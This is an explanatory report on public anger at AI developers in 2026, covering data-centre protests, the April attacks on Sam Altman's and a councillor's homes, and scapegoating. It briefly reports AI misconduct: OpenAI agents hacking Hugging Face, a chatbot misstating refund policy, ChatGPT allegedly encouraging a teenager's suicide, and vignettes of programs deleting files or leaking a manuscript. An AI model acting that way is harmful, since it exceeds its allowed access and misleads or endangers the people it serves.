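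Many people seem to want to punish AI systems that cause harm. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima, Cha and colleagues surveyed 3,559 people in two studies. Participants wanted to punish automated systems, although they did not credit them with mental states and did not believe that punishment would deter anything or give the systems what they deserved. They were also unwilling to let the systems own assets, which the systems would need to pay a fine.

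A court can accept that a program made a mistake and still make its owner pay. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and in February 2024 ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

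## Anger at AI developers in 2026: votes, threats and attacks

Jake Moffatt could take Air Canada to a tribunal because its chatbot had cost him a known sum of money. Most people who were angry about AI in 2026 had no such claim. They were worried about losing their jobs, or about a data centre (a warehouse of computers for training and running AI models) proposed near their homes. They turned to elections, protests and local councils instead. Some people made threats, and in April there were attacks on the homes of an AI executive and a city councillor.

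### What the polls asked

The Pew surveys found that a growing majority of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs. Stanford University's yearly AI Index has broader data on whether AI-powered products and services make people nervous. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels to the Industrial Revolution* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 52% of people in the countries surveyed were nervous in 2025, two points more than the year before. In the United States the figure was 64%.

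Neither question mentions the companies that build AI. People may be nervous about what employers or governments will do with the technology, and they can expect fewer jobs without being angry at anyone. *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, cites a more relevant survey, in which most voters thought that AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be mostly harmful. AI developers set much of the pace, so this is at least partly a criticism of them.

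### Five complaints

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Americans are pessimistic about AI mostly because of immediate concerns, such as automation at work and damage to human relationships. The main complaints differ in how much evidence supports them and in who could resolve them.

The complaint about jobs has moderately good support for young people in some occupations, though some employers also use AI as an excuse.

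People who live near planned data centres object that the centres use enormous amounts of electricity and water, sometimes in regions that already suffer from drought. Whether a data centre raises its neighbours' electricity bills depends on how much it pays the utility. If supplying it costs the utility an extra $200 million a year and it pays $150 million, a million households making up the difference would each pay $50 more a year. If it pays $220 million, each household could save $20. In the United States, state regulators usually approve these rates, so they share responsibility for the effect on bills with the utility and the developer.

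Parents complain about what chatbots say to children. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. In such a case a court can examine the conversations, but establishing what a teenager would have done without them is much harder.

Writers, illustrators, voice actors and musicians say that AI developers trained models on their work without consent or payment, and that the models are now replacing them. In June 2025 an American judge partly agreed about the copying, ruling that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books but had no right to build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle the case.

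The last complaint is that AI could escape human control and kill everyone. Prominent researchers and some heads of AI companies share this fear. The harm has not happened, so nobody can settle the complaint by investigating a past event, as the FAA did with the router in Arkansas.

People who share one of these complaints may reject another. Someone who thinks chatbots are useless is unlikely to fear that they will end humanity, but people with either view may vote against a data centre.

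### Councils, protests and the midterms

Opponents of data centres can have the most influence locally, because a company usually needs a council's permission to build. In April 2026 voters in a town of 12,000 people near St Louis removed all the incumbents on its council after they approved a data centre. That month Maine looked set to become the first American state to temporarily ban the building of new data centres.

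In Indianapolis, councillor Ron Gibson supported a data centre in the historic Martindale-Brightwood neighbourhood. In April, organisers with the Black Church Coalition warned that he and other councillors who seemed to go against their constituents' wishes could face opposition at the next election. *Indianapolis Leaders Consider Data Center Halt* (Hedrick, 2026) reports that a city commission rejected calls for a moratorium in July, but the council's president, Maggie Lewis, planned to propose one anyway. By December the issue was driving campaigns against sitting councillors (Indianapolis Business Journal, *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors*, 2026).

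Other protesters have gone to Washington or to the developers' offices. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Dutch city of Utrecht in 2023, wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. A separate American group, PauseAI US, held a demonstration on Capitol Hill in April 2026. Its head, Holly Elmore, had earlier expelled two activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who wanted to use civil disobedience. They founded Stop AI in 2024 and protested at OpenAI. Reichstadter also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters.

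Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the midterm elections of November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale described AI as a newly prominent issue in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. But Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

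Both assessments could be right, because candidates may talk about an issue that changes few votes. The survey that Platformer cites found AI rising in importance to voters faster than any other issue, but an issue can rise quickly and still matter to few people. If the share of voters naming AI as their main concern rose from 2% to 6% in a year, it would triple, but 94% would still name something else.

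Transformer also reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups favouring stricter safety rules did well. This is weak evidence of what voters thought about AI, since a group's record depends on which candidates it backs. In a year when Democrats won easily, a group that had mostly supported Democrats would have looked successful whatever its position on AI.

### The attacks of April 2026

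On the morning of 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at Gibson's home and left a note with the words "No Data Centers". Gibson told CBS News that the attack had endangered his child. Police called it an isolated, targeted incident, and the FBI helped investigate. Investigators did not identify a suspect in the days that followed, so the note was the main evidence of a motive. Opposition to data centres had been strong across the county, but this was the first time it had turned violent, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026). Gibson continued to support the project.

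Early on 10 April, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to an outside gate and injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break in and threatened to kill the people inside.

Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled to California to kill Altman. They say he was carrying a document that opposed AI, called for the killing of AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, lists two federal charges: attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. Bloomberg's *Texas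 Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports that California prosecutors added charges including attempted murder and attempted arson. He could face life in prison.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, according to the Associated Press (2026). At a hearing on 8 July, the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026) adds that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of a trial, but that the defence was not seeking it then.

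The alleged motive was fear that AI would destroy humanity. Moreno-Gama had predicted human extinction on a blog that reporters attribute to him. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, he may have shared the belief of many peaceful campaigners and acted on it because he was ill.

Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over an apparent gunshot from a car outside Altman's home. Several news outlets called this a second attack on him, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that it had no connection to Altman and that nothing suggested anyone was targeting his home. Police released both people, and prosecutors had not formally charged them when Metro Weekly (2026) reported on the case later that month. OpenAI had no obvious reason to play down an attack on its chief executive, so its denial is fairly good evidence that the shot had nothing to do with AI.

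### How PauseAI and Stop AI responded

Both groups condemned the firebombing and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. But he had used their online forums. PauseAI said that he had joined its public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

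Stop AI said he had introduced himself on its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When someone told him it would, he stopped posting. In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Goldman (2026) quotes Elmore as saying her organisation was being "really smeared" with a connection to the attack.

The groups have an interest in distancing themselves from him. Still, 34 messages in two years are little evidence that he played much part in PauseAI, and investigators can check what he wrote.

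In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. He disappeared after a dispute within Stop AI, in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence and allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

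### Are threats becoming more common?

In mid-April, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* found "no clear trend of AI-related violence to date". By September, local officials were receiving threats over data centres and police were arresting residents at public meetings, according to *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026). An arrest at a meeting does not necessarily indicate violence, since police may remove someone merely for refusing to stop speaking.

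Two attacks in one week could easily be a coincidence rather than the start of a wave. If six unrelated attacks took place on random days in a year, the chance that at least two would fall within a week of each other would be about 45%.

To establish a trend, researchers would have to count threats the same way over several years. They would also have to allow for the growing number of data-centre proposals, because more disputes would produce more threats even if each dispute were no angrier than before. Officials may also be more likely to report threats after a widely publicised shooting. Security companies have useful records, but they also sell protection, so they gain if clients believe the danger is growing.

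### Who raised the temperature

San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the firebombing should make the country reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Altman wrote on the day of the attack that people's fear of AI was justified, but asked them to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". People then disagreed about whose rhetoric was to blame.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic* and has long followed both protest groups, blames campaigners who insist that extinction is near. She names Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and argues that such language can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by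 force. He thinks that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment, and that protest groups are not to blame for violence merely because they exist.

Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replies that the heads of AI companies have been warning about the technology for a decade. In 2014 Elon Musk spoke of "summoning the demon", and in 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In January 2026 Amodei wrote, "Humanity needs to wake up."

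Campaigners and executives have issued much the same warning, so a frightened person could have picked it up from either. Campaigners usually add that the companies must stop, which gives their listeners someone to oppose, while the companies add that they can build the technology safely. Neither message is a call to attack anyone. Millions of people have heard these warnings and almost none have become violent, so the warnings alone cannot explain the firebombing, though they might have influenced someone who was already unwell.

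A warning can be true and right to give even if it makes violence slightly more likely. John Snow's findings about cholera could have turned a crowd against a water company, but Londoners still needed to know what was in their water. The case against a speaker is stronger if he exaggerates or names individuals as murderers.

The argument about extinction also has little to do with the shots in Indianapolis. People can oppose a data centre because of its water or electricity use without having heard of Yudkowsky or read anything by Altman.

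Altman responded that people should settle their differences through the democratic process. Platformer agrees that people who can restrain AI companies by voting are less likely to turn to violence, but objects that OpenAI has repeatedly fought attempts to regulate it. The company lobbied against a California safety bill, which the governor vetoed, and for a weaker AI law in the European Union. It also backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harm caused by its models if it had not acted recklessly or intentionally and had published safety reports.

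## Where the comparison between AI and past scapegoats holds and where it fails

James Poulos wrote on the conservative site Blaze Media in 2026 that AI "has become the perfect scapegoat". He argued that the 2008 financial crisis, the Covid-19 lockdowns and inflation had already ruined many Americans' prospects, and that people attack AI because they cannot attack those. Other critics argue nearly the reverse, that complaints about "AI" protect the executives who decide how to use it. The disagreement is partly about the target, since someone who is angry at AI may be angry at a program, the company that built it, or an engineer or councillor who happens to be near it.

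### Five questions and three targets

The questions that helped with Robert Hubert and Admiral Byng have different answers for each target:

| Question | AI systems | AI developers and their leaders | Staff, local officials, foreign-born engineers and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they cause the harm? | Sometimes, as one cause among several | Often in part, depending on the complaint | Rarely more than a small part |
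| What is the evidence? | Records of what the program did | Court records, contracts, internal messages | Sometimes only a person's job or nationality |
| Is the punishment in proportion? | Unclear, since a program may feel nothing | Mostly votes, lawsuits and calls for regulation, but also a firebombing | Threats, shots at a home, suspicion of whole nationalities |
| Can they defend themselves? | No, their makers speak for them | Yes, with lawyers, lobbyists and press officers | Officials can, but a worker on a temporary visa has little chance |
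| Who gains from the blame? | People who would otherwise have to answer for the harm | Rivals, politicians, employers with their own failures to hide | Competitors for their jobs, and more powerful people who escape blame |

People can tell a program's part in a harm from a person's, at least roughly. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read about two cases and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that offered the AI system, and the system itself. About 36% of the jurors gave the system some fault in at least one case. The system was given some fault in 37% of judgments about a program that had deleted a firm's files and 40% of those about one that had leaked a manuscript, but in only 16% of those about a fake kidnapping in which a user had misused AI. The company had also contributed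 to the harm in the first two cases, so the difference may not be due to the program alone.

### The case that the pattern fits

Poulos describes displacement. He thinks people feel able to fight the "clankers", a slang insult for robots, "in a way they cannot fight their own downward mobility". He adds that critics on the left and right treat AI as a threat unlike any other and suspect that anyone who mentions another cause is making excuses, a suspicion that is hard to refute.

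The backlash has other features of scapegoating. People suspected AI in the November ground stop mainly because of the timing. Some people blame it for a shortage of junior jobs that, in Canada at least, began before ChatGPT existed. Employers benefit from blaming AI for layoffs they wanted anyway. *The Scapegoat Machine*, an essay on bias, argues that people also blame AI for inequalities that institutions created and recorded in their data long before anyone trained a model on that data.

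But people's older grievances don't show that AI is blameless. Someone who lost her savings to inflation can also lose her job to software. Poulos offers no evidence that the people who have fared worst since 2008 are the angriest at AI, which researchers could test by comparing regions. In the 2026 survey by Jacobs, office workers felt more threatened by AI than manual and service workers did, which is not what we would expect if Poulos were right. Poulos also concedes that AI leaders have forecast the end of paychecks and careers, so some people fear AI because they believe those forecasts.

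Software that has absorbed old bias can also do new harm. In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid, a young Black man, for thefts in New Orleans. He had no connection with the crime and had never been to Louisiana. The warrants cited "a credible source", but *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines* (Malik, 2023) recounts that this source was a false match by facial-recognition software. Police jailed Reid for six days because of that match.

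### The case that it fails

AI developers constantly respond to their critics, while most historical scapegoats had little chance to answer their accusers. On 16 November 2026, for example, Sam Altman said that Silicon Valley's pitch for AI had missed the mark, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI's Altman acknowledges public anger over data centers* (2026). AI companies can also lobby legislatures and hire the best lawyers, unlike the prisoners held at Chillon during the Black Death.

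AI developers' wealth and power allow them to defend themselves, but don't show whether the accusations against them are true. The banker Jakob Goldschmidt was also powerful, and Glick expected accusers to choose people who seem powerful.

A better argument for holding AI developers responsible is that they chose to build the technology. Nobody in Strasbourg had poisoned a well, whereas AI developers publicly announce each new model. Some of them have also warned that AI could kill everyone. The obvious response is the title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. Developers commonly reply that a less careful rival would build it if they did not. That might justify their decision, but they still made it. However, a developer is answerable only for harms it could have foreseen and prevented.

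Some of the harms are also well documented, such as the copying of pirated books. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that people need not wait for a catastrophe to see the damage. The risk is that a proven charge makes unproven ones more believable. For example, evidence that Anthropic obtained training data from pirated books doesn't show that AI has raised anyone's electricity bill.

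Finally, much of the fear concerns the future, and nobody can falsely blame a company for an event that has not happened. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that almost everyone there and at OpenAI believed their systems might "kill us all" by the end of the decade.

People can scapegoat someone for a disaster they only expect, as the people of Strasbourg did before the plague arrived. But the fear there rested on confessions under torture, while people who fear AI can cite what its developers say freely and what their systems have already done. For future harms, it is useful to ask how good the evidence of danger is and whether the proposed remedy is proportionate to it, as a pause in development might be and a petrol bomb would not.

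### Does talk of "AI" hide the people who decide?

Malik blames Reid's arrest on the people who built the software, trusted the match and misdescribed it to a judge. He borrows the social scientist Rumman Chowdhury's term "moral outsourcing", which means blaming machines for human decisions. His column also said that AI was neither very clever nor very powerful. That claim is badly out of date, but his argument about who decides does not depend on it.

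Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, applies a similar argument to an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Houser thinks this drew attention to the agents' independence and away from the company's lax security. She calls superintelligence "the ultimate accountability sink", meaning that it absorbs blame so nobody has to answer for what happened. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise regards the fear of extinction as a story the industry has imposed.

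An agent can act independently and its maker can still be negligent, which weakens this view. If a dog tends to run off, its owner has more reason to hold the lead. Coxon's warning also named the companies and accused them of not "acting responsibly", so it hardly distracted anyone from them. Houser herself accepts that the alarm got more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation, although a bipartisan safety bill had stalled.

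Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, agrees with Houser that AI will not exterminate humanity, but thinks belief in that danger may help the movement against big technology companies. The political response so far fits his expectation better than hers. But if the danger is not real, as he thinks, a movement that grows because people believe in it may punish the companies for the wrong thing, a difficulty that those who think the danger is real don't face.

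Some people have predicted since 2023 that the public would come to regard AI research as shameful, and that this could slow it more than any law. Recruits would go elsewhere, investors would sell and suppliers would refuse to deal with the companies. Supporters could argue that such a boycott is peaceful and puts pressure on people whom regulators have failed to restrain. But stigma spreads by association. In these predictions, landlords turn researchers away, siblings stop calling them, and the companies struggle to hire even office cleaners. A junior employee would then suffer as much as the executive who gave the orders, or more, since the executive has more money to fall back on.

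### Can a machine be a scapegoat?

A program can be a scapegoat in the full sense only if people can wrong it, and most people seem to doubt that they can. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants how much the AI systems they used could feel pain and pleasure, and 66% answered zero for both. People who saw more of a mind in AI were barely more likely to blame it.

People may still want to punish an AI. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, review an experiment in which a computer program divided money unfairly. Participants gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would get less, though they later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which a court makes the developer pay but the victim still feels that the real culprit has escaped. They add that it is unclear what a court would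 punish, since a program can exist in many copies and versions.

Philosophers distinguish moral agents, which can deserve blame, from moral patients, which can be wronged. If a program is neither, blaming it falsely does not wrong it. If it could suffer but could not understand right and wrong, it would not deserve punishment, however much damage it had done. The same is true of the animals that medieval courts put on trial. If a program were both an agent and a patient, it could be guilty or innocent, as a person can.

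We don't know whether any AI system can have experiences, and there is no agreed test for it. A system's appearance is a poor guide because its designers control it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) notes that people grant moral status to AI systems based on their interactions with them, which depend on the interface. The safest claim for now is that people can scapegoat a machine without knowing whether they have wronged it.

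They can certainly wrong other people by doing so. The same paper describes an "ethics sink", in which officials mistake a machine for a moral agent and so fail to notice that nobody has taken responsibility.

### When anger moves to weaker people

Anger at the powerful has moved onto weaker people before. Both the shepherds of 1320 and the rioters at Hughesovka turned on Jews, the shepherds after targeting royal castles and the rioters after targeting the police. This does not always happen. The Luddites of Nottinghamshire, for example, often spared fair employers.

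Around AI, some of the clearest evidence concerns users and victims. After the mock jurors had divided the fault, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear any. The jurors then had to divide the fault again. Three of them had given identical first answers in the manuscript case, but they moved the system's share in different ways:

| Share of fault (%) | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
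|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First juror's second answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second juror's second answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third juror's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first juror gave the system's whole share to the company. The second raised everyone's share in proportion. The third reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's. If a court deducts the victim's share of fault from compensation, a victim who lost $100,000 would receive $90,000 under the first juror's split and $75,000 under the third's.

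In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI system, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. Most of these jurors may have just scaled up their first answers, as the second juror did. In 26 cases the victim or user received more blame than scaling up would explain. The extra blame could partly reflect people changing their minds, since no comparison group answered twice without hearing the rule.

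Other experiments find people blaming the human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when the person's teammate was an AI than when it was another human. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants sometimes blamed the user for not having walked away. Participants did not need to be angry at a developer first, so these experiments show that blame can fall on the human but don't explain why it shifts from one target to another.

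### Indian and Chinese engineers

On 21 May 2026, a post on the social network X described an Indian engineer at Meta who had received a layoff email while visiting Bengaluru. The post blamed AI for such layoffs and drew more than two million views, though nobody has verified the story. *Why a post about a Meta layoff triggered a wave* quotes hostile replies, including "That's at least 3 fewer Indians". Indian engineers at companies like Meta often hold an H-1B visa, which ties them to an employer. If they are laid off, they may have only 60 days to find another.

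The replies were mostly about immigration and cheap labour, and they did not accuse Indians of building AI. The hostility is also older than the post. In the summer of 2025, nearly 700 hateful posts about Indians on X drew 281 million views, according to The Financial Express, which cites the Center for the Study of Organized Hate. The center's report, *Anti-Indian Racism on X* (2025), links the increase in hostility to a worldwide backlash against migrants. Firstpost lists FedEx and Walmart among the companies that have faced this racism, and neither is an AI developer. AI layoffs seem to have given people a new occasion for an existing prejudice. If anger at AI were the cause, AI companies' staff would probably suffer more than FedEx's, but nobody seems to have made that comparison.

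Suspicion of Chinese engineers has a firmer connection with AI because foreign governments do try to steal the technology. According to Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which relays the *New York Times*, spies working for China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate rivals are targeting AI companies more aggressively. Investigating a particular suspect can therefore be a form of accountability, but it becomes scapegoating when the suspicion extends to everyone of the same origin. In October, after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room, the conservative site HotAir published *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

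General suspicion of foreign-born engineers could fall mostly on innocent people. Suppose that 20 of 20,000 such engineers are spies, and that a check catches 18 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 200 people. Of the 218 people flagged, 92% would be innocent.

American investigators have made such mistakes before. Wilkins (2026), in *The US Government Has a Track Record of Falsely Accusing People*, describes cases from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ended in 2022. The University of Tennessee dismissed the physicist Hu Anming over charges that relied on a poor machine translation, and the courts later cleared him. An anonymous tip led to the arrest of the chemist Feng Tao. The tip came from a visiting scholar who was blackmailing him in a quarrel over authorship. Wilkins wrote about these cases after officials alleged that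 a woman close to Jensen Huang, of the chipmaker Nvidia, was a Chinese spy. Huang says he does not believe the allegation, and China's foreign ministry calls it unsubstantiated.

*'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) reports that, according to lawyers and activists, the targeting of Chinese researchers in the United States has increased again. They are concerned about government policy and rivalry between states. Their account is not evidence that the American public has turned its anger at AI developers against Chinese engineers.

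### Conspiracy theories about Jews

Several prominent people in AI are Jewish, including Altman, so attacks like those on Goldschmidt could recur. Sivak (2026), in *Jewish success in AI is fueling an old debate about antisemitism*, worries that success will breed resentment, but describes no incident. The claim that Jews control AI has appeared online. In December 2026 Justis4u (2026), an anonymous user of the social network UpScrolled, wrote that "Zionists" control the industry, but a single post doesn't show how many people agree.

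The available research does not measure accusations that Jews are to blame for AI. CyberWell's *AI Generated Antisemitism* (2026) examines 307 antisemitic items that people had made with AI. ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, reports that nearly a quarter of the people initially surveyed for one study endorsed three or more antisemitic conspiracy theories. So there is an audience for such accusations, but no good evidence yet that anger at AI is enlarging it. The ADL study also found that a chatbot could weaken belief in such theories by offering facts and counterarguments, which suggests that some believers are honestly mistaken.

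### Blaming the protesters

Powerful people can also blame people with less power. In 2026 hundreds of people in Box Elder County, Utah, protested against a planned 40,000-acre data-centre site. Its lead investor, the television personality Kevin O'Leary, said he had "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that he later said he had "no evidence".

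Some foreign interference is real. In June OpenAI reported that fake accounts with suspected links to China had tried to influence the debate (Collins 2026, *OpenAI says suspected fake China-linked accounts tried to sway the debate*). Alethea, a company that tracks such campaigns, found Russian, Chinese and Iranian media spreading complaints about data centres. But Richards points out that most of Alethea's examples repeated accurate American journalism, and Alethea says it did not try to measure whether they changed anyone's mind. Worrying about her electricity bill does not make a resident a foreign agent, even if Chinese state media share her worry. O'Leary's accusation made the protesters easier to dismiss, but unlike most people in their position, they could fight back, and he now faces a defamation lawsuit.
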